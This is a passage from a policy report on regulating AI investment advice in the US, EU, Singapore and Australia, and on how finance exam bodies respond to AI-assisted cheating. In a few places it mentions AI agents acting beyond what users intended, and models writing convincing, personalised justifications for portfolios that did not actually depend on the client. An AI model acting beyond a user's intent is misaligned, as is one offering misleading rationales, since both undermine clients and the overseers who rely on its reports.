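Whether a chatbot's maker counts as an investment adviser under US law depends partly on an exception for publishers. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a man whose adviser registration the SEC had revoked to keep publishing investment newsletters. The court reasoned that his advice was impersonal because every subscriber got the same text. A chatbot's answers change with what users say about their age, savings and plans, so its maker would find this exception hard to use. The maker would probably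 argue instead that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of advising on securities, much as it might in the UK.

The SEC has not yet made clear whether general-purpose chatbots that give investment advice must register as investment advisers. Brian Daly, who directs its Division of Investment Management, still treated the question as open in a speech in February 2026. Robo-advisers, which are built to give such advice, have registered for years and owe clients the full fiduciary duty.

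The SEC has tried once to make a rule on this kind of technology, and it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The proposal, issued in July 2023, would have required brokers and advisers to identify cases where their predictive software put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, and to eliminate or neutralise the conflict rather than just disclose it. Critics, including two SEC commissioners, objected that the definition of the technology was so broad that it could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. The rule would have dealt directly with an assistant that steers clients toward funds that pay commission, but only at registered firms, so it would not have covered a general-purpose chatbot.

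FINRA has applied its existing rules to generative AI. In a June 2024 notice, it reminded members that these rules are technology-neutral and apply whether a broker builds the tool or buys it. A broker must supervise its chatbot's messages to customers as it supervises messages from its staff. In later guidance on AI agents, FINRA warned that they may act beyond what the user intended and that their decisions can be hard to trace.

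Enforcement has focused on firms' claims about their AI. In March 2024 the SEC settled with two investment advisers, Delphia for $225,000 and Global Predictions for $175,000. Delphia had falsely claimed that its AI used clients' data to choose investments. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Such cases deter exaggeration, but they don't deter firms from using a poor model that they describe accurately.

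Agents that trade have made the gaps more pressing. In June 2026, a month after Robinhood's launch, seven House Democrats sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. They asked when an agent or its developer must register, what liability developers bear, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties. They also asked whether the SEC had required limits on funding or order size, and whether it had examined the risk that agents trained on similar data would all trade the same way. They urged the SEC to return to the issues raised by the withdrawn proposal.

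Regulation Best Interest applies when a broker makes a recommendation. If an AI agent is only a third-party tool that the customer chose, the broker has recommended nothing and the rule does not apply to the agent's picks. That argument is reasonable for a customer who connects her own software, but weaker for agents built into the broker's app, where the broker chooses which models to offer and suggests what customers might use them for.

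### The European Union

European rules on investment advice also apply when a firm uses AI. In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, told firms that they must act in clients' best interests whatever tools they use, and that their boards remain responsible. Its statement covers staff who consult a public chatbot without telling their managers. If an adviser at a German bank pastes a client's details into ChatGPT and forwards the answer to the client, the bank has therefore given that advice and must be able to show that it was suitable. In March 2025, ESMA warned the public that AI tools available online are not authorised or supervised to give investment advice.

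The EU's AI Act regulates the technology itself but adds few requirements for investment advice. Its heaviest duties apply to a list of high-risk uses, which includes judging people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance but not recommending investments. A bank's system for deciding on a €5,000 loan therefore faces stricter requirements than its system for advising someone how to invest €500,000. Advice systems must still tell people that they are dealing with an AI. The Act also regulates the makers of general-purpose models directly, which financial law mostly does not, but those duties concern documentation and large-scale risks, not whether a portfolio suits its owner.

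The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It lets people claim for harm from defective software, such as injury, property damage and destroyed data, without proving negligence, but it does not cover purely financial loss. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. An investor who loses money on a chatbot's advice therefore has to rely on national law.

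### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's financial regulator uses voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and develops toolkits with banks. Mills describes this approach as practical but dependent on trust between regulators and industry, which other countries may not be able to copy. The approach mainly reaches the financial firms that take part.

Australia is the more interesting comparison for chatbots because it regulates a wider range of advice. Its definition of financial product advice includes general advice, meaning a recommendation or opinion intended to influence someone's decision about a product, even if it ignores their circumstances. A business normally needs a licence to give either general or personal advice, and general advice must carry a warning that it does not take the person's situation into account. A chatbot that recommends a fund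 therefore seems closer to needing a licence in Australia than in the UK. But the advice must be intended to influence the decision, or reasonably appear to be, and that is hard to establish for a general-purpose model. The broad definition also has little effect if nobody enforces it against chatbot makers, and Australia's government has so far mostly issued voluntary guidelines on AI.

### Can a model be a fiduciary?

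In their 2024 paper *Can ChatGPT Plan Your Retirement?*, Andrew Lo and Jillian Ross name three things a model would need to advise clients: financial expertise it can tailor to each client, trustworthiness, and compliance with regulation. They consider expertise the easiest to add and trustworthiness harder, because a model can give good and bad advice in the same pleasant, convincing way and has nothing at stake in the result. They think finance is a good place to work on the problem, since its laws, regulations and court cases form a long record of how advisers have wronged clients.

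AI systems have no legal personality, as the Law Commission has confirmed and Mills notes, so a model can't owe a fiduciary duty or be sued. The duty falls on the firm that uses the model, and whether the firm can meet it differs between the two parts of fiduciary duty.

The duty of care requires a reasonable inquiry into the client's objectives. Chatbots often answer a short message without one, but a firm can have its program ask about retirement dates and spending needs before it recommends anything. The duty of loyalty concerns conflicts of interest. A model that favours American shares because they featured heavily in its training data is biased, but nobody profits from the bias, so it is not obviously a conflict. There is a clear conflict if the model is set up to favour funds that pay its owner commission. A firm could therefore meet its duty of loyalty and still breach its duty of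 care by giving every client a lopsided portfolio.

The hardest part is proving that the advice suits the client. A human adviser keeps notes on the reasons for a recommendation, and a regulator can check them and question the adviser. A model will write such notes for any portfolio. When the largest model in Ross and Lo's test had web search, its explanations became more personal while its portfolios became more alike, so such notes are poor evidence that the client's circumstances affected the advice. To show that they did, a firm would need to change one fact about the client at a time and record whether the advice changed.

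Some human advisers would fail that test too, since advisers tend to give different clients similar portfolios. The law requires advice to be in the client's best interest but does not require the adviser to feel concern for the client. If a firm can show through tests that its system responds sensibly to clients' needs, and the firm pays when the system fails, the fiduciary standard itself does not seem to rule the system out. Lo and Ross's worry about trust applies most strongly where no firm takes responsibility for the model.

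### Which response fixes which fault

Regulators and their critics have proposed several remedies. The measured faults suggest that each would fix something different.

| Response | What it could reduce | What it would mostly miss |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | False belief in protection | Wrong figures and lopsided portfolios |
| Wider perimeter | Advice that ignores the client's plans; lack of redress | People who get no advice because services withdraw |
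| Testing before release | Outdated limits, slanted portfolios, overreaction to one answer | Changes after release |
| Liability | Large losses that a client can prove | Small or hidden losses |
| Live supervision | New errors; many agents trading alike | Poor advice to one person |

The FCA's survey found that many people who use AI for their finances wrongly believe they have formal protection, and disclaimers could correct that belief. They would not reduce the American tilt that Winder and colleagues found. A saver who read a disclaimer would know more about her position but might have a weaker claim, because a clear disclaimer can protect the person who gives the advice, as *Hedley Byrne* shows. The FCA's request does not address this side effect.

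A wider perimeter would require the chatbot to find out about the flat before recommending share funds, and would give the saver a right to complain if it did not. But it would also reduce access to advice. The prompts that Choukhmane and colleagues collected show that most savers write too little about their finances, so a regulated service would have to ask follow-up questions, and some savers would give up. Makers might also block investment questions altogether in countries that required a licence, even though most people would have been better off following GPT-5.2's advice than continuing as they were. The designated-activities route looks like the best compromise, because it could impose the duty to ask questions without the full cost of authorisation.

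Testing before release would address the largest number of measured faults, and it is cheap, as the $98 audit by Bakshi and colleagues showed. A regulator could publish a standard set of such checks and require the makers of any product that recommends investments to report the results. The FCA's AI Lab already lets firms test systems with its help, but it serves firms that choose to take part. (A licensing exam for models would be a different kind of test.)

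However, tests go out of date. A chatbot that quoted the right capital gains tax rate in September 2024 would have been wrong by November, because the rate changed in between. Tests must also use the product as savers get it. Judging by OpenAI's reply to Which?, a test with search switched on might have missed the errors the researchers saw.

Liability gives chatbot makers a reason to keep checking their products after release, but its effect depends on the size of the possible loss. If a maker has to pay for its mistakes and one pension-transfer answer in a hundred costs the user £30,000, the expected cost is £300 an answer, more than a year's subscription at £20 a month. The maker would probably refuse such questions or send the user to a human adviser, which is a good result for an irreversible decision. If one savings-account answer in a hundred costs the user £1,000, the expected cost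 is £10 an answer, and the maker might keep answering but check rates against an official source first.

Few people would sue over the smaller loss, though, and a client whose fund charges 0.5 percentage points too much may never notice. A free ombudsman makes it easier for those who do notice to complain, but it can't help with a loss that nobody sees. Liability would therefore work much better alongside tests for hidden costs and slanted advice.

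Live supervision means watching how systems behave while people use them. Mills recommends that the FCA build its own AI tools for this, with human supervisors still making the decisions, because some risks don't show up at any single firm. If thousands of agents run on a few models that make similar predictions, as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro did in the study by Kim and colleagues, they could buy or sell the same shares at once while each firm's records looked normal. Pooled trading data could reveal the pattern, and reports of near misses could warn other firms about an error before it spreads.

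Authorised firms must answer the FCA's questions, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot outside the regulatory perimeter has no duty to report advice that nearly harmed a customer's pension, so supervisors may not learn of it. Rusu's request for disclaimers also depends on voluntary cooperation. Whether any of the stronger responses could reach the services most savers use therefore depends on the perimeter review that Mills proposed, or on governments acting without it.

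## What exam bodies can do when AI passes their tests

Exam bodies decide what their credentials certify, but not whether a chatbot needs authorisation. Models that pass finance exams create three problems for them. Candidates can use a model to cheat, honest candidates may spend years learning to do what a model does in seconds, and people will ask why nobody licenses a model that can pass the exam.

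### What cheating does to a credential

Employers rely on most holders of a credential being competent. In an invented example, 100 candidates take an exam and 40 of them are competent. If 90% of the competent candidates and 15% of the others pass, 45 people pass, and 36 of them, or 80%, are competent. Now suppose that 30% of the weaker candidates cheat with AI and always pass. Those 18 pass, along with about 6 of the other 42. The total rises to about 60 people, of whom only 60% are competent.

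The pass rate has risen from 45% to 60%, so an exam body that watched only that figure might think its candidates were better prepared. Making the exam harder would not help. Suppose a harder version passes 70% of the competent candidates and 5% of the honest weaker ones. If nobody cheated, about 90% of those who pass would be competent. With 18 cheats, the share would fall to 58%, because the harder questions fail some competent candidates, while the model can still answer them.

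| Invented exam, 100 candidates | Competent people who pass | Others who pass | Competent share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 36 | 9 | 80% |
| 18 cheat with AI | 36 | 24 | 60% |
| 18 cheat, harder exam | 28 | 20 | 58% |
| Supervision cuts the cheats to 3 | 36 | 12 | 76% |

Copying answers from AI has only recently become a worthwhile way to cheat. A Level I candidate who copied ChatGPT's answers in 2023 would probably have failed, but one who copied from a leading model of late 2025 would have passed easily.

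### Back to the exam hall

CFA Institute already supervises its candidates in person. It reports that in February 2026 candidates sat the Level I and Level III exams at 458 test centres in 378 cities. CFA Institute therefore had less reason to change its exam security after the AI results than bodies that let people sit exams at home.

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which has nearly 260,000 members and more than 500,000 students, decided to end the remote exams it introduced during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, told the *Financial Times* that cheating methods were outpacing the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams*. One student told the newspaper that a friend had photographed exam questions and given them to a chatbot.

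ACCA has ended most of its remote exams, according to its *Withdrawal of remotely invigilated exams*. It stopped selling remote sittings of its on-demand exams on November 4, 2025, and moved its fixed-date exams into test centres from March 2026. Students in countries without a centre can still sit exams at home, as can anyone taking ACCA's sustainability diploma. ACCA cancels the result of a student who books a remote exam for one country and sits it in another, so students can't travel to get around the rule.

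Most ACCA students already took their exams at its centres, but some of the others had good reasons not to. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports concern about students with medical conditions or very long journeys. ACCA offers these students extra support at its centres, which may help those with disabilities but not those who live far away. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows some online tests but acknowledges rising reports of malpractice.

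The Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP), which runs the FRM exams, also offers a certificate in the risks of AI. The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions, and candidates can take it at a test centre or remotely with online supervision, according to GARP's *RAI Program and Exam*. A short certificate is probably worth less to a cheat than an accounting qualification. Still, models handle multiple choice better than any other format, and they can answer the questions from a photograph of the screen.

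### What CFA Institute has said and changed

In CFA Institute's official response to the exam results, reported by InvestmentNews in October 2025, Chris Wiese said that professionals must "challenge, validate and interpret AI outputs", especially in complex or novel cases. In July 2026, CFA Institute (2026) launched a research series on AI and capital markets. Its author, Mona Naqvi, expects that as analysis becomes abundant, professional competence will depend more on judgement, ethics and the ability to govern complex systems.

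The curriculum has moved more slowly. In May, CFA Institute (2026) released the version for exams from February 2027, which changes about a quarter of the Level I exam. One new reading introduces data science, AI and LLMs, and is meant to give candidates the vocabulary and concepts to engage with these subjects (CFA Institute, 2026). It is one of 11 modules in quantitative methods, which makes up 11 to 14% of Level I, so if the questions were spread evenly across modules, it would account for about two of the 180.

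The new material on shares may matter more for checking a language model's work. Candidates will learn to forecast revenue, profit margins, investment and financing separately, and to weight several scenarios by probability. A reviewer needs that understanding to find the weak assumption in a discounted cash flow model. Such models were among the workbooks on which Claude Fable 5.1 lost the most marks.

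Practical Skills Modules come closest to an analyst's daily work, but CFA Institute said when it introduced them that it would not grade them as part of the exam. David Sanders, who leads the surveys of practitioners that shape the curriculum, described them as "self-led and not assessed" in *Navigating the CFA® Program* (2026), a presentation to candidates in August. The Level I module on financial modelling consists of 60 videos, practice exercises and 50 multiple-choice questions. A candidate could hand much of that to an AI agent, so a completed module is weak evidence that the candidate can build a spreadsheet.

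Sanders also said CFA Institute wants to assess skills more directly because candidates, who used to be skilled professionals with gaps in their knowledge, now tend to have some knowledge and gaps in their skills. Employers also now want applicants who can start work at once, whereas they used to hire bright people and train them. CFA Institute has picked 12 skills to prioritise, including the use of generative AI in research. Beyond today's questions and essays, it is considering, in order of difficulty, case studies, project submissions and live simulations in which candidates make decisions under pressure. Sanders gave no dates for these formats.

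### Rules for planners who use AI

Financial planners' bodies have concentrated on how their members use AI. CFP Board, which awards the Certified Financial Planner (CFP) mark in the United States, requires planners in its code of conduct to take reasonable care when they select, use or recommend technology, and to have a reasonable basis for believing that its results are reliable. CFP Board (2024) confirms in its guide to the rule that it covers advanced AI tools. CFP Board (2025) added a checklist for applying the existing code to generative AI, without creating separate AI rules.

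The Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB) owns the CFP mark outside the United States. In June, FPSB (2026) published guidance under which planners remain responsible for their advice, whatever tools they use. Its 2025 survey of more than 6,200 planners helps explain the guidance. Two-thirds said their firms used AI or planned to within a year, and 30% named client risk profiling among the ways planners use it.

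Planners' responsibility alone may also achieve little in risk profiling. The models that Bakshi and colleagues tested moved clients' portfolios two to three times as much as a changed risk answer justified. Even a conscientious planner can't detect this from one client's sensible-looking portfolio, because the fault appears only when someone compares many pairs of clients. CFP Board or FPSB could run such comparisons on the tools their members use and publish the results. CFP Board's rule requires planners to have a reasonable basis for trusting a tool, and the published results would give them one.

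The bodies are also changing what they teach. Scottish Financial News reports that ACCA is adding AI and data science to its curriculum, along with training modules that simulate problems in real time. CFP Board is raising its continuing-education requirement to 40 hours under rules that begin to take effect in 2027, according to Financial Planning's *CFP Board resets timeline for 40-hour CE requirement* (2026). In *Leading the Future* (2025), CFP Board recommends that future planners take courses combining the use of AI tools with ethics and coaching, and promises to explore new certification pathways.

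That report came from a working group of 15 senior people, many of them from wealth managers and companies that sell advice software. The group describes four scenarios for 2030 and concludes that human planners are indispensable in all of them. But in one scenario, called MyAI, AI assistants take over technical advice and displace a large share of planners, and those who remain serve clients with complicated needs. By its own account, then, the profession could survive while many planners lose their jobs, which makes the group's conclusion less reassuring than it sounds.

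### Do people still need the basics?

The case for testing basic knowledge is that nobody can check an answer without some idea of what a right one looks like. Sanders argues that a user needs this knowledge to ask the right question, interpret the result, and then vary the assumptions to see how much the result changes.

Suppose a client with $1.2 million wants to draw $50,000 a year in today's money, and inflation is 2%. If a model leaves out inflation, it will give a required return of 4.17%. Someone who knows that the portfolio must also keep up with prices will see at once that the answer has to be above 6%, but someone who doesn't will see only a precise figure with tidy working.

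One argument for no longer testing what AI models do reliably is that examiners already allow calculators, and nobody thinks worse of an analyst who can't do long division. Ingrid Tierens argues on CFA Institute's blog that each step from pen and paper to calculators, spreadsheets and Python raised the standard for basic competence without ending the profession. The three levels of the CFA exam take over 900 hours of study, and candidates could spend some of that time learning to question a company's managers instead.

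It is also uncertain whether knowledge makes people good checkers. As a model improves, its user sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them. If a model gets 1 answer in 100 wrong, an analyst who reviews 20 answers a day will come across an error about once a week. CFA Institute cites a warning from the international body of securities regulators that people may defer to AI systems when they shouldn't.

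The calculator comparison is imperfect, though, because a calculator gives the right answer to whatever sum its user chooses, while a model may choose the wrong sum, use last year's figure or rely on a rule that has changed. This is a good reason to keep testing the knowledge candidates need to roughly check an answer, such as the minimum a required return must cover, but a much weaker reason to test whether they remember a formula's exact form.

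Exam bodies could replace much of this argument with evidence by giving the same AI-written reports, some with planted errors, to charterholders, people who have passed only Level I and people who have never studied finance. The case for the exam would be strong if charterholders found 60% of the errors and the untrained group found 20%, but the 900 hours of study would need a different justification if both groups found 20%.

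### Tests that depend on the person

An oral exam is hard to cheat in and lets the examiner ask candidates to explain their answers, but it is expensive. In August 2026, 13,940 people sat Level III. Giving each of them half an hour with two examiners would take 13,940 examiner hours, or about 1,740 eight-hour days, for one sitting of one level. Examiners also differ in strictness, and a nervous candidate may do badly for reasons unrelated to the job. Examining a random tenth of those who pass would cost less. It would show roughly how many passes are undeserved and might deter cheating, but most holders of the credential would still never have faced an examiner.

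Practical tests are also open to cheating. A graded spreadsheet project is closer to real work than a multiple-choice question, but candidates would do it at home over several days, and a model can already do much of it cheaply. More realistic tasks therefore make it harder to know who did the work. Live simulations in a test centre avoid this problem, but the exam body would have to keep writing new cases and find each candidate a seat for half a day.

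An exam could also let candidates use AI, as their employers will. To be fair, everyone would need the same model with the same settings. But if that model gets 97% of the questions right by itself, a candidate who copies its answers will pass, and the exam will measure almost nothing about the candidate. The examiners would have to use questions that the model gets wrong. Among the complete questions they used, Lin and colleagues found only 47 that every model got wrong, which isn't enough for a single Level II paper, and the next model would probably get some of those right.

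It may be better to give candidates no model and test how well they check AI work. They would get an AI-written note on a supermarket chain with, say, six planted errors. One might be a comparison that uses year-end inventory for the chain and average inventory for its rivals. Candidates would earn marks for each error they found and lose some for each correct statement they flagged, since a reviewer who doubts everything is of little use. Existing test centres could run this exam and computers could mark it. It would also test the skill that CFA Institute says its charterholders need.

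Exam bodies could instead rely more on work experience, but that may be changing too. Kanokogi expects analysts to move from doing the work to evaluating it. Beginners who mostly review a model's output will make fewer mistakes to learn from. Besides hours and references, CFA Institute could ask candidates for a log of decisions, with each view and the reasons for it recorded before the outcome is known. Supervisors should grade the reasons, because returns over a few years depend mostly on luck.

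All of these options depend on judgement remaining a human strength. Paul OBrien, who commented on Tierens's post, asked what judgement is, whether it is more than an algorithm, and whether AI will match the median analyst in five years, in ten or never. If models learn judgement as they learned the curriculum, they will pass exams that focus on it too. Accountability would last longer, because a body can revoke a person's credential however capable models become, but that threat works only when somebody notices the bad advice.

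### What a licence exam for a model would need

General-purpose models have none of a licensed adviser's obligations, as PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out. One response would be to require a model to pass an exam before it advises anyone. The Series 65 would be easy to give but nearly useless for this purpose, because it was designed for people and allows 38 wrong answers out of 130.

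A proper test would need questions that the model can't have seen. Examiners could write them after the model's training data ends, as happened with the Japanese exams in the study by Sugiura and colleagues. They would also have to retire each question once they had sent it to the model developer's servers.

A test for rare serious errors would need many questions. A model that answers all 130 Series 65 questions correctly could still have a true error rate as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases, a model would have to handle about 300 different cases without making one. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000. Examiners should also repeat each case, because a model that gets a case right nine times out of ten will usually pass it on a single try. Ten tries would expose at least one failure 65% of the time.

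Most of the cases should be conversations with simulated clients. Another model could play the 62-year-old with savings of 300,000, who mentions his retirement date and spending needs only if asked. The examiners would check whether the adviser asked for both, whether it warned that the money would run out, and whether its portfolio changed when the examiners changed one fact. Simulated clients are probably clearer and more patient than real ones, so the opening messages should come from real people, as they did in the study by Choukhmane and colleagues.

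The licence would have to cover a particular product, including the model version, its instructions and its tools. DeepSeek-V3.2's score on the auditing task depended heavily on the software around it, so a licence for the model alone would mean little. The maker would need to retest the product after every update. Rerunning the test would be cheap, judging by Bakshi and colleagues' audit, but writing fresh cases and paying experts to check the marking would cost far more.

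A firm would have to hold the licence, because a model can't pay compensation. The firm would report failures, handle complaints and lose the licence if the product got worse.

No regulator or professional body appears to have proposed such an exam. The closest proposal is in CFA Institute's *Response to the FCA's Review into the long-term impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), its submission to the Mills Review, dated February 24. It recommends stricter standards and "gating conditions" as AI systems gain freedom to act for consumers, but does not specify the conditions, which could include a licence exam. It also recommends that firms test systems as consumers actually use them, not only as the firm intends.

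The submission asks the FCA to regulate AI systems by what they do for consumers. It warns of "advice by architecture", in which an interface steers people as an adviser would without formally making a recommendation. Taken literally, judging systems by what they do would bring a general-purpose chatbot that builds portfolios under FCA regulation, which is further than the FCA has been willing to go. But CFA Institute opposes a separate AI rulebook. When it published the submission on March 31, it asked instead for practical guidance by the end of the year on how existing rules apply (CFA Institute, 2026).

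Its strongest evidence is a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of the kind of firms that would hold such licences. In that survey, 84% of firms had someone accountable for their AI framework, but 46% only partly understood the AI they used. If both figures cover the same firms, at least 30% had someone accountable for AI that the firm did not fully understand. CFA Institute wants those managers to show a working knowledge of each system's purpose, limits and likely failures, and wants one identifiable point of responsibility for consumer outcomes.

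CFP Board's report also includes audits of AI advice in one of its hypothetical scenarios, where Congress passes an Algorithmic Responsibility in Financial Advice Act in 2029. The act requires regular audits of some AI-driven services and human oversight of any AI that acts as a fiduciary. The closest existing programmes are the FCA's AI Live Testing and Supercharged Sandbox (FCA, 2026), which let firms try out their systems with the regulator but are not licence exams.

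A certificate showing that a chatbot had passed an adviser's exam could also mislead savers. Many people who use AI for their finances already wrongly believe they have a formal route to redress, and a certificate would probably persuade more of them. They would have such a route if the licence came with a responsible firm and a right to go to the ombudsman.
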